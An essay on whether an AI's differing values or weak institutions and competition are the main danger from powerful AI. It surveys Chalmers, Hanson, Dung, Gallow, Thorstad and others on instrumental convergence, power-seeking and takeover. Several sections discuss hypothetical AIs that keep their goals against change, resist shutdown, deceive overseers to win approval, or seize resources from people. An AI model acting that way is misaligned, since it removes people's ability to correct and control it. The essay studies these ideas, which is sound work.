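# Are Differing Values the Main Danger from Powerful AI?

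## What the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to exceed human ability at most mental tasks, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what would make such systems dangerous. Many think the danger lies in the systems' values. They argue that a powerful AI whose goals differed from people's would remake the world to serve its own goals. Others answer that people with opposed values already live together peacefully through law and trade. They see the danger in weak institutions, competition, or the loss of income and resources.

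A philosopher and an economist raised the question in 2010. The philosopher, David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took up the older idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and each generation surpasses the one before. He wrote that if a powerful AI with more than human intelligence has the wrong values, "we can expect disaster (relative to our values) to ensue". The wrong values need not include a wish to harm people. Chalmers did not expect humans to survive in the long run if the system valued scientific progress and was neutral on human existence. If it valued human life, but only as one case of conscious or intelligent life, he thought the chances of human survival would still be unclear.

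The economist Robin Hanson replied that April in a blog post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*. He thought that Chalmers had offered no reason to fear robots beyond the familiar reasons to fear foreigners, and that trade, contract, law and treaties keep the peace among strangers who share few values. After comments on the post persuaded him that readers had missed his main point, he added a note on 6 April, complaining that the common obsession with how much robots' values differ overall from ours "distracts us from worrying effectively". He did not deny that people have something to fear from robots, or that robots' values make a difference.

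### Values, and whose values

In ordinary speech, "values" suggests moral principles, but people debating AI use the word more broadly. Chalmers includes goals, desires and preferences, and concedes that describing machines this way may be a sort of anthropomorphism. In this sense, an agent's values are the things it wants for their own sake, and they show in the outcomes it ranks higher and works towards. Things wanted only as means do not count, so someone who wants money only to buy a boat values the boat and not the money.

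Value divergence is how far an AI's ranking of outcomes departs from that of the people it affects. Two rankings can match on most comparisons and still differ on the one that matters most. Chalmers's science-loving machine, for example, agrees with most people that discoveries are good. Unlike most people, though, it would choose a world with a great discovery and no people over a world with people and no discovery.

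The people an AI affects also disagree among themselves, so its values may be close to one group's and far from another's. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) analysed 172 research articles and found that writers often use "value alignment" imprecisely. McKinlay and colleagues' own definition includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that the research rarely defines values at all. According to the paper, many researchers rely on ready-made lists, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and rarely question whether their datasets and benchmarks reflect those values.

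"Alignment" has the same gap. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that the usual description, an AI that acts in accordance with human intentions or values, does not specify whose intentions or which values. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano partly closed this gap by defining an AI as aligned with an operator, H, if it is trying to do what H wants it to do. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its competence. An assistant that buys H apples because it believes H likes them is aligned with H even if H prefers oranges.

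Other writers use "alignment" differently. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a usage in which an AI is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, which makes alignment largely a matter of competence. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a researcher in the field, distinguishes an AI that behaves as its user intends from one that acts on its user's values. People ask a translation app only to translate, but an AI that had taken over most of their decisions would need values close to theirs. The essay leaves open how close.

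In Christiano's usage, an AI is always aligned with someone in particular. An AI that faithfully tries to do what a company's owner wants will rank outcomes much as the owner does, but its ranking may differ greatly from those of the owner's rivals or the people who live beside the factory. Aligning the AI better with the owner doesn't help them, because the difference comes from the owner rather than the AI.

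### Shared tastes and care for us

An AI that "shares our values" could want the same kinds of things for itself that we want for ourselves, or it could want things to go well for us. These two are easy to confuse, and they can have opposite effects.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) considers a robot that learns what people want by watching them. If the robot sees that a person wants coffee in the morning and adopts that desire as its own, it will want coffee for itself, which doesn't help anyone. A useful robot would instead want the person to have coffee.

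Suppose that a pot holds *C* cups, and that *u*(*c*) is the worth of *c* cups to anyone who likes coffee. The human drinks *h* cups and gets *u*(*h*). A robot with her tastes takes *r* cups and gets *u*(*r*). Since *h* + *r* cannot exceed *C*, once the pot is empty every further cup for the robot has to come from the human. A robot that cares for her has *u*(*h*) as its goal, so the two have nothing to fight over. The function *u* is the same for both robots, but the first counts its own cups and the second counts the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built this kind of care into a formal two-player game in which the human knows what she wants, the robot does not, and the robot's payoff is the human's actual reward.

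Both parties to the 2010 exchange saw the distinction. Chalmers noted that designers could make an AI value the fulfilment of human values, or make it value the same things that humans value. The first design might lead the AI to fulfil our values by changing them, and the second might leave us "competing over objects of value". Hanson observed that if you fear that richer neighbours will outbid you for sea views, you should hope that they prefer mountains. His remark concerns tastes, and differences in taste can indeed help, but they don't make up for a lack of care in a machine that is neutral on human existence. Any protection from such a machine has to come from an outside restraint, such as law, or from the machine's own interest in dealing with people.

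### The rival explanations

Four other explanations of the danger compete with differing values.

- **Weak law and coordination.** War and theft happen where the parties cannot make binding commitments or monitor one another's key acts, and Hanson wants more effort to go into improving both.
- **Competition between developers.** Companies or states that slow down to make their AI safer lose ground to those that do not, an argument that *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) sets out among several others.
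- **Competition between obedient AIs.** An obedient AI reliably does what its owner wants, whether or not that is good for others, so owners with opposed aims can bring their AIs into conflict even if every machine works as its owner intends.
- **Scarcity of resources.** Humans and AIs may need the same space and energy, as Chalmers himself warned, and the poorer side can lose them by being outbid as well as by being robbed.

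A person can accept any of these without the rest. *Disentangling arguments* counts six separate arguments for working on AI safety and suggests that this variety may be a sign of motivated reasoning, since a field may be keeping its conclusion while changing its reasons. It also offers a more charitable comparison with nuclear weapons. Before anyone had built one, people could have worried about deliberate use, accidental launch, a chain reaction larger than anyone expected, or political instability. Those reasons were just as mixed, but the overall concern was sound.

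A single disaster can also have more than one explanation. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Katja Grace (2020) imagines a businessman, Bob, whose company will struggle unless he buys an AI to plan its strategy, in which case it will thrive. Bob suspects that if people keep buying such AIs, the AIs will control everything within several hundred years, but he probably doesn't hesitate to buy one. The AIs, which value only the nominal success of certain businesses, eventually put all the resources in the universe into a host of thriving twenty-first-century firms. Their strange values contributed to that result, but so did Bob's choice and the failure of the AI's makers and legislators to keep him from having that choice. Grace concludes that it may make no sense to attribute such an outcome to one party's values.

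### Three readings of "main source"

If several conditions had to come together, calling one of them the main source of the danger can mean at least three things.

On the necessity reading, the danger would vanish if AIs cared for us, even if laws, rivalries and scarcity stayed as they are. Bob's story fits this reading, since AIs that cared about people would not have devoted the universe to balance sheets. But the answer depends on whom "us" includes. AIs that cared for everyone would not harm other people to advance their owners' interests, whereas AIs that cared only for their owners might. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* raises the possibility that AIs end up aligned with companies that pursue profit and do not fundamentally care about people, or that they help a small group seize power. Even AIs that cared for everyone could be dangerous, because a well-meaning agent can make mistakes.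 Christiano lists accidentally building an unaligned AI among the errors an aligned AI could make.

On the sufficiency reading, differing values would bring disaster even under good institutions. Bob's story counts against this reading, because a law that stopped firms from handing over control would have made the same AIs harmless, provided that they could not evade or overturn it. Sufficiency therefore depends on how much power the AI has, and it is most plausible for an AI that no court or coalition could restrain.

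On the leverage reading, additional effort does the most good when it goes toward values. This claim compares remedies, so it depends on how hard each one is and how much work people have already put into it. Suppose it would take another century to make Bob's AI care about people, but a legislature could pass the law within a year. Effort should then go to the law, even though the AI's values were necessary for the disaster.

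Let *p*(*v*, *i*) be the chance of disaster after effort *v* on the AIs' values and effort *i* on institutions. Necessity is the claim that *p* falls to zero once *v* is large enough to secure full care, with *i* at its present level. Sufficiency is the claim that *p* stays near one however large *i* becomes, as long as the values remain wrong. Leverage is the claim that one more unit of *v* would lower *p* by more than one more unit of *i* would.

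In his sentence about disaster, Chalmers mainly claims that a powerful AI having the wrong values is sufficient for disaster. In a footnote to it, he considers Hanson's 2009 argument that it matters more for AIs to be law-abiding than to share our values. Chalmers answers that an AI much more powerful than us, with values sufficiently different from ours, would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. He keeps to this position in his 2012 reply to commentators, where he holds that even an approach that relies on existing social mechanisms needs AIs whose values fall within an appropriate range. He comes close to claiming that wrong values are also necessary for disaster when he writes that superintelligent systems that share our values could presumably make the world accord with them. He says much less about leverage.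 He asks which constraints on AI would be beneficial in principle, largely sets aside the practical problem of imposing them, and admits that competitive forces may push developers to ignore them.

Hanson focuses on where effort would help most. He writes of distraction and "better priorities", and he recommends that humans and robots live intermingled under the same institutions. In a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, he repeats the line about distraction and grants the footnote's point that reliance on law "is not guaranteed to work in all possible scenarios". But he judges enforcing contracts far easier and safer than trying to prove that no future machine will ever hold values we dislike.

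To that extent, Chalmers and Hanson are addressing different questions. An AI beyond the reach of any law could be as dangerous as Chalmers fears, and work on law could still be the better use of effort now, for example because it makes such an AI less likely to arise. Their claims conflict only if sufficiency holds in most of the futures people should expect. In that case, better institutions could not protect anyone from an AI with the wrong values, and Hanson's advice would fail his own test of effectiveness. Hanson expects robots to resemble foreigners, with whom people can trade under shared laws, while Chalmers expects differences in power too large for that comparison to hold.

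## The case that differing values are the main danger

People who, like Chalmers, expect AI to become far stronger than humans have built a longer argument on that expectation. They argue that capable AI systems will pursue goals, and that intelligence alone doesn't make those goals human ones. Resources and survival are useful for most goals, and a strong enough system can take the resources it wants, including those people need to live. It would then displace people even if it had no wish to harm them.

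The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a careful version of this case in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). He argues that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI that could disempower humanity, by which he mainly means extinction or perpetual oppression, and that incentives and poor coordination will lead someone to build it. He expects some of these systems to be misaligned, because aligning AI with its designers' goals appears to be a hard technical problem and many actors might build powerful systems. Disempowering humanity is useful for a wide range of misaligned goals, so he argues that such systems will try to do it and that those capable of it will succeed. Dung's argument therefore includes one of the rival explanations, weak coordination, as the reason anyone builds dangerous AI, and relies on the AI's values to explain what it does once built.

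### From a goal to a takeover

Companies have a reason to build systems that pursue goals. Grace (2022) explains in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system without goals might do almost the same thinking, but a person would have to work out what to ask of it at each stage. Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that developers can already turn a language model into an agent by adding software that takes an objective from the user, has the model draw up a plan, and carries it out.

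However, goal pursuit comes in degrees. Grace describes a spectrum with a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. A robot that follows a huge number of simple rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for a new way to do it. Grace adds that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways, so buyers may not want the most goal-directed AIs. Future AIs will plausibly pursue goals to some degree, but a takeover requires a strongly goal-directed agent.

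According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not bring human goals with it, so an agent of any intelligence could want anything. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the examples of an AI that wants only to make paperclips and one that wants to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The thesis is that such minds are possible, not that anyone will build one. Gallow thinks it fair to suspect that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want. The argument that strange goals are likely also depends on the claim that developers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they intend.

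*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews reasons to think that an AI system could end up with goals its developers did not intend. Developers often reward a stand-in for what they want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines telling a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Training can also leave an agent with the wrong goal even when the reward is right. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

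Thorstad doubts that such errors will grow into disasters in systems that understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer fast. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. Dung had already answered a similar point from Matthew Barnett in a forum discussion of the paper. Dung wrote that nobody doubted a sufficiently intelligent AI could understand human values. The difficulty is getting it to share them, and a more powerful system trained on people's approval might learn to win that approval by deceiving them. GPT-4o's refusal cannot settle the matter, because a system would refuse whether it cared about people or had only learned what they like to hear.

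The next step is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Both expected intelligent agents to want to survive, keep their present goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Survival is the simplest case because, as Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Even a machine that only calculates the digits of pi could use more matter and energy, and Bostrom observes that humans are made of matter it could use and might get in its way.

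Whether an agent could take what it wanted depends on its lead over everyone else. Chalmers calls an AI superintelligent if it surpasses the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. He expected such systems within decades of human-level AI, unless a war, a ban or something similar intervened. Grace's outline of the argument also allows for AIs to gain control gradually, as their greater intelligence brings them more resources. Barnett doubts that any one system would get so far ahead. He argues that the strength needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology, just as inventing a gun gives nobody much of an advantage once other people have guns too. Dung replied that a world full of strong AIs also poses a difficulty, because every new system must either avoid catastrophic misalignment or meet other AIs able and willing to stop it.

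If all these steps hold, an AI that is merely neutral about human existence, like Chalmers's science-loving machine, could still cause a catastrophe. In a line Gallow quotes, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result would be the death of everyone on Earth. Bostrom also thinks catastrophe is the default outcome, but he hedges far more. Gallow points out that Bostrom never sets out a careful argument for this view and labels most of his claims as speculative.

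Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the stronger view to a wide readership in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A blog post, *If anyone builds it everyone dies review part 2*, identifies alignment as the crux of the book's argument. The reviewer disliked the book's talk of machines that want to win, since nobody says this of a weather model on a supercomputer. But he eventually accepted its central claim that superintelligent AI threatens human existence because nobody knows how to align it.

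### What scarcity adds

Shortage can be part of the danger from differing values rather than a separate explanation. Grace gives the example of one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Their goals are compatible in principle, because everything could be a red cube. But both projects use energy, and if there isn't enough for both, the two people are probably at odds.

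Suppose there are 100 objects, and it takes one unit of energy to paint an object and one to cut it into a cube. With 200 units, both people get everything they want. With 150, if the first paints every object, the second has only enough energy left to cut 50 cubes. Their tastes haven't changed, but now each unit one of them gets means one less for the other to use.

Those who see values as the main danger can accept all of this and reply that scarcity harms the weaker party only if the stronger party doesn't care about the weaker one. Parents who run short of food usually feed their children first. If the painter were stronger but also wanted the cube-maker to do well, he would stop painting in time to leave her some energy. She would not lose everything, though both would still end up with less than they hoped for because there would not be enough energy for all they wanted to make.

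A critic could use the same reasoning to reply that differing values cause trouble only when resources run short, since the difference did no harm with 200 units of energy. Someone who considers values the main danger must therefore also claim that the shortage will never end. This is true if the goals are open-ended. If the painter wants as many red things as possible anywhere in the universe, for example, no finite supply of energy is enough for him.

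### Goals with a limit and goals without one

Some agents would gain little from controlling everything. Grace mentions those that are easy to satisfy and those that care only about the near future. A worked example shows how much limiting an AI's goal might protect people.

Suppose that an AI holds five of the world's six units of resources and people hold the last one. If the AI tries to seize that unit, there is a 1% risk that it loses everything. Suppose first that the AI has a single project to finish, and that its chance of success is 1 − *e*^(−*R*), where *R* is the number of units it ends up with. With five units the chance is 0.9933, and with six it would be 0.9975. Gaining the last unit would raise the chance of success by about 0.004, but the risk of losing everything lowers it by about 0.01, so the AI does better to leave people alone.

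Now suppose its success is proportional to *R*, as it would be if every unit of resources yielded another batch of paperclips. The sixth unit adds 20% to what it can achieve, and the 1% risk offsets only a small part of that gain, so seizing the unit is worth the risk.

| | Goal with a limit: 1 − *e*^(−*R*) | Open-ended goal: *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping five units | 0.9933 | 5 |
| Trying to seize the sixth, with a 1% risk of losing everything | 0.9875 | 5.94 |
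| Highest risk at which seizure still pays | about 0.4% | about 17% |

The limit makes the AI cautious without making it care about anyone. If the AI grew strong enough to bring the risk below about 0.4%, it would take the last unit as well, because it would still gain a little and it gives no weight to the people who lose. If it started with one unit instead of five, it would accept a risk of up to about 37% to get the rest. A limited goal therefore protects people best when the AI already has most of what it needs and attacking is still dangerous for it. Some goals leave even less to gain. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk and so defeat the agent's purpose.

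An AI with a short horizon has less reason to seize power, because a takeover uses up time. Suppose that an AI produces five units a year of whatever it values, and that after one unproductive year spent seizing power it could produce six a year. Over *H* years it produces 5*H* by carrying on and 6(*H* − 1) by taking over. Even if the takeover is certain to succeed, the AI gains from it only if it looks more than six years ahead.

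How reassuring this is depends on which agents people build. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) expect companies to want AI workers that pursue long-term goals on their behalf. They argue that if some AIs turned out to be indifferent to human affairs, developers would be under strong pressure to design others that were not. Even if most AIs had modest or short-term goals, one could have an open-ended goal, and people would then depend on the others to restrain it. The arithmetic also leaves out the possibility that the AI would get more from bargaining than from seizing power.

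### Whether most goals favour power

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, and Gallow uses decision theory to test it. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who has desires and chooses rationally. He then draws her desires at random, without favouring any outcome in advance, and works out which acts they would make rational.

Gallow distinguishes between resources being useful to have and being rational to pursue, which Bostrom's definition conflates. A billion dollars would be useful to Gallow, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

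He proves that in a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either. With more acts or several stages of choice, he finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that leave her more choices later. In one example, she can either take the day's prize and end the game or wait for the next day's prize. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, the first will be her favourite one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten.

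A similar calculation favours keeping her desires. If Sia changes them, her new desires will lead her to one outcome, whereas if she keeps them, she can later choose whichever of two others she prefers. If all three outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even this part of Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

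Gallow denies that these biases add up to a drive for power or survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. The bias towards further choices pushes her to pull the trigger. The same bias might count against getting rid of humans, because other agents keep forcing new decisions on her and she could have fewer to make without them. A bias also doesn't make an act probable. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best, and that researchers need evidence about the desires AI systems actually acquire.

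Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour power. Thorstad examines a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), who measure an agent's power by how well it could expect to do from its present position, given uncertainty about its goals. In their model, positions with more options give an agent more power under most ways of assigning rewards. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on.

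Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then developers would have an easy way to make AIs harmless. Or they could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike. If so, counting states was never a good guide to how an agent would treat being switched off.

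Tarsney offers a partial defence of convergence. He too draws goals at random, but he assumes less about the agent's surroundings than the earlier theorems did. He finds that power is useful for most goals, but which of two options gives more power often depends on what the agent wants, because each may open up outcomes that the other doesn't. This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome could not do better by choosing anything else, whatever it wanted. So convergence best predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents that most worry Chalmers and Yudkowsky. Tarsney does not endorse the whole case for catastrophe, because he is unsure that alignment will be hard.

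Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because they define outcomes differently. Gallow lets Sia care about how she gets a result, so a world that she seized and a world that someone gave her are different outcomes, and she might prefer either. Tarsney's agent ranks only final outcomes, however it reaches them, so an option that includes every outcome another option offers can never be worse.

People care how they achieve their goals. Thorstad would have plenty of uses for the money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that for catastrophe to follow, an AI must not only find power useful but also give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. Convergence can explain why an AI that doesn't care about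 us would have reason to seek power, but proponents of the argument still have to show that developers will build such an AI.

### From conflict to destruction

Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If such AI arrives anyway, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might detect and disable the systems that would otherwise do so. Destruction here means extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not AI political control alone. Cappelen and colleagues think it unsafe to rely on the AIs' goals, because they expect those goals to conflict with ours when resources are scarce and people plan to keep AIs under control.

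Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states favour their own citizens, pursue long-term aims and come into serious conflict with other people, but these facts alone are not a good reason to think that states will destroy humanity. That argument would also need a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people in charge of them.

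Svarc also objects that instrumental convergence does not specify how much power an agent will seek. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but more power is not always in his interest. An AI might also want to defer to people, avoid violence or respect procedures. Svarc says Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI's best course is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity, and he finds no argument for that in their article. He also uses their point about market pressure against them, arguing that developers have much stronger incentives to build AIs with no desire to destroy humanity than to build AIs that are not indifferent to humanity.

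In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to much of this. They had never claimed that alignment was bound to fail, or even that its chances were extremely low. But they see a difference between AIs and states. States deter one another because each can do the other serious damage, while humans may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are. Their argument also covers a period of thousands of years, over which they think even conflict between states carries a serious risk of an extinction-level catastrophe.

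Cappelen and colleagues accept that Gallow has weakened some of the traditional arguments for convergence, at least for someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals. They respond by assuming more about the AI's circumstances. People may constantly destroy AIs and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. An AI that wanted to survive would then be more likely to do something catastrophic. They therefore split the estimate into three parts: how likely the AI is to seek power and survival, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen.

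Both replies strengthen the argument by adding something other than values. In the reply about deterrence, the danger comes from opposed goals combined with a large gap in power, since states with equally opposed goals can avoid ruin when they can hurt each other. In the reply about hostile treatment, people help cause the conflict by how they treat the AI, and they could change that without changing what the AI wants for its own sake.

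Dung made a similar concession when replying to Barnett, who had objected that large countries do not share the rest of the world's goals, yet do not try to conquer it. Dung answered that a unified human agent with enough power and no concern for other people's freedom or welfare would plausibly try to take control. But he thought the outcome was hard to predict if the agent were less unified or cared about others to some extent.

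## The case for law and institutions over shared values

If opposed goals lead to ruin only when one side is strong and united enough to ignore the other, people might gain more from good institutions than from perfecting machines' goals. Hanson has argued this since 2009. He compares AIs with foreigners, with the people of a country where one might retire, and with the next generation. His critics think these comparisons are unreliable because both sides are human and neither is vastly more able than the other.

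### Choosing a country

In an October 2009 blog post, Hanson described asking his law and economics students what kind of future robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were weak, short, stupid, easy to kill and without values of their own. When he asked how they would treat him if he chose to become a robot, they said he should lose all human privileges. Around the same time, two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agreed that it was very important for future robots to have the right values. Hanson was glad that most of them could accept high-status, highly capable robots, but he thought they were overlooking the larger issue.

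He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would want to live near people they already knew and liked, in a place where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap, and theft and violence were rare. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about the job market but would otherwise want much the same things. Few would look for a nation of short, sickly people or consult a survey of the inhabitants' values.

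Hanson argued that as long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be both able and law-abiding, because able robots make better trading partners. Once robots far surpass people, he expected people to resemble retirees, with few skills to offer, and to need robots mostly to respect their property. He thought people could then live comfortably on their "retirement income", provided that robots kept the peace with people under the same law that robots used among themselves.

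He allowed that values would still matter somewhat. Robots with the vote might overturn the law, and very unhappy robots might revolt. Tastes would matter too, since hikers crowd one another's trails, while people who like the same food give local shops a reason to stock it. But he expected peace and productivity to matter much more.

The comparison with emigration assumes that people can choose among countries whose courts already work and can usually leave if they choose badly. People living among superhuman AIs would have nowhere else to go, and AIs might run the courts. Hanson's case therefore depends on his claim that AIs would keep the law working because they would need it for their own dealings.

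### Three fears and two priorities

Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* lists three standard reasons to fear foreigners, one of which is that they are strangers. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so killing an unexpected stranger on sight was probably their best course. Hanson thinks this explains the fear of robots but doesn't justify it, because people now keep the peace with strangers through trade and law. This requires only that strangers know what behaviour to expect from each other and speak languages that someone can translate.

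Another is the fear that richer people will outbid you. A century ago, people with a strong inherited preference for working with horses could foresee that cars would lower their wages relative to other people's. The horses did far worse, because most horses' work was worth less than the cost of their upkeep. As with the sea views, differing tastes would reduce this problem.

The last fear is of war and theft. Hanson argued that people had greatly reduced both over the past few centuries by learning to coordinate on a large scale, which he thought relied little on empathy with distant people. He concluded that differing values matter mainly for the fear of strangers, which he considered largely irrelevant in the modern world.

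That conclusion is too strong. A neighbour who cares about you won't rob you even when the police are away, so care also protects people from theft. But Hanson is right that modern trade doesn't depend on care. A Brazilian farmer and a Korean shipping company can honour a contract without caring about each other, and if one breaks it, the other can go to court.

In a note he added to the post, Hanson sets out two priorities for living with strange and possibly powerful creatures. One is to make the division between them and us matter less than other divisions. If the two groups live intermingled, many natural alliances will include members of both. For example, if AIs owned some shipping companies and people owned others, all of them might campaign together against higher port fees. An AI company that turned on the human owners would lose allies it needed.

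Hanson's other priority is for people and AIs to use the same institutions among themselves as they use with each other. If a special court heard only disputes between people and AIs, the AIs could shut it down without endangering their contracts with one another. If one court heard every dispute, an AI that bribed a judge to cheat a person would also weaken the court that protected its own contracts with other AIs. Hanson's students wanted the opposite of both priorities, with robots set apart as a lower class under different rules.

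### AI as the next generation

In a 2012 journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, Hanson compared AIs with descendants, a term he applies loosely to anything, biological or mechanical, that originates from us and echoes us in its details. Overlapping generations compete for resources, and older ones often want younger ones to stay loyal to their religion, nation or customs. Hanson sees both conflicts in Chalmers's paper. He likens Chalmers's worry about competing with AIs over objects of value to old people's worry that the young will treat them badly, and the worry about AIs having the wrong values to parents' wish that their children will live as they did.

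Hanson also argued that the intelligence explosion needed no special explanation. The human population doubled roughly every hundred thousand years when people foraged and every thousand years when they farmed, and the industrial economy has doubled about every fifteen years. A similar jump in the growth rate would produce an economy that doubles every few months or less, and Hanson thought the jump should start within a century or so if it comes at all. Average scores on intelligence tests have also risen by about three points a decade in rich countries. Chalmers replied that three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, far short of the gap between a mouse and a human. He doubted that economic and cultural growth would close that gap within centuries, and he thought Hanson had given no argument for such a large acceleration.

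Hanson's preferred remedy is for courts to enforce contracts for retirement and bequest. People already save in midlife, when they can earn most, and rely on strangers to provide for them in old age. In rich countries those strangers usually keep their promises, though crime, taxation and inflation sometimes reduce the savings. A bequest could also pay the young to preserve particular loyalties after the old have died. Hanson notes that, at ordinary interest rates, the old would have enormous sums to pay with. At 5% a year, for example, 1,000 dollars grows to about 131,500 dollars in a century.

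Hanson expects such contracts to last because breaking them would be dangerous for the powerful as well. If AIs cheated human pensioners, other parties might start to doubt contracts in general, and a large society depends on contracts. He thinks AIs would therefore have to respect people who had little else to offer them, though it is disputed whether this risk would protect people's property.

Part of this plan goes beyond existing law. As Hanson acknowledges, courts enforce few conditions on bequests today, because people dislike letting the dead control the living. His growth forecast also creates a problem for the courts. If the economy doubled every three months, it would grow 256-fold during a two-year lawsuit. Faster courts would solve this, but AIs would presumably have to run them, and people would then rely on AIs to judge their claims against other AIs.

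The comparison with families has another weakness. Hanson himself writes that natural selection gave humans enough empathy for vulnerable infants and elderly relatives to keep the species going. Peace between generations has therefore always rested partly on care, which an AI might not have. Hanson could answer that strangers in rich countries also keep their promises to the old. But those strangers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so they have personal reasons to want such promises kept.

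Hanson made the same comparison more sharply in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They wanted progress to slow until researchers could give an AI a stable and desirable goal. Hanson called people who seek such thorough control "value totalitarians", because they would sacrifice growth to prevent unwanted changes in values, as political totalitarians do to prevent unwanted changes in politics. He thought the plan would work only if AIs with a transparent design came early and were efficient. Every team would also have to use good values, or the first to succeed would have to stop all the others. He distrusted the concentration of power this required but accepted that the plan deserved consideration.

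The person who reposted the comment objected that we could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, and nobody would conclude that we should treat it like one. An AI's builders also shape its values whichever method they use, so leaving those values alone doesn't avoid the choice. Another reader pointed out that people rarely have both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors, but an AI might.

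Hanson and his critics also differ about how much change would be acceptable. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation in which Katja Grace told Hanson that it would be bad if most of the value of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she considered good. He answered that human values had changed greatly throughout history and that we should expect this to continue. On his view, some of what Chalmers calls disaster would be the kind of change that our ancestors would have disliked in us. That answer addresses a future whose inhabitants have strange tastes, but it doesn't help people who would not survive to see that future, whom Hanson relies on law to protect.

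### What outsiders can check

Law also has an advantage for people who did not build the AI, since hardly anyone could tell whether an AI cared about them. A blogger who replied to Hanson's 2009 post granted that an AI that cared about us would be better than one that only traded with us. Being able to buy things from the world economy is good, but it would be far better if the whole economy were devoted to pleasing you.

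The argument starts from the difficulty of predicting an agent cleverer than yourself. You can know that a chess grandmaster will beat you without knowing which moves she will make. If you can't work out what an agent with good values would do, you can't judge from an agent's behaviour whether its values are good. Suppose someone who claims to act for the greater good pushes you in front of a train. To find out whether he was sincere, you would have to repeat his calculations and trust his information. It is much easier to check whether he broke a rule against pushing people in front of trains.

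People already control companies mostly through rules, with penalties for breaking them, although they mostly judge their friends by their values. A company paid to make red paint cheaply may pollute a river, because nobody paid it to care about clean water. Compliance with rules is also easier to check than values. It is hard to establish whether a company gave its workers proper toilet breaks, but it would be virtually impossible to establish whether its policy on breaks best serves everyone's values.

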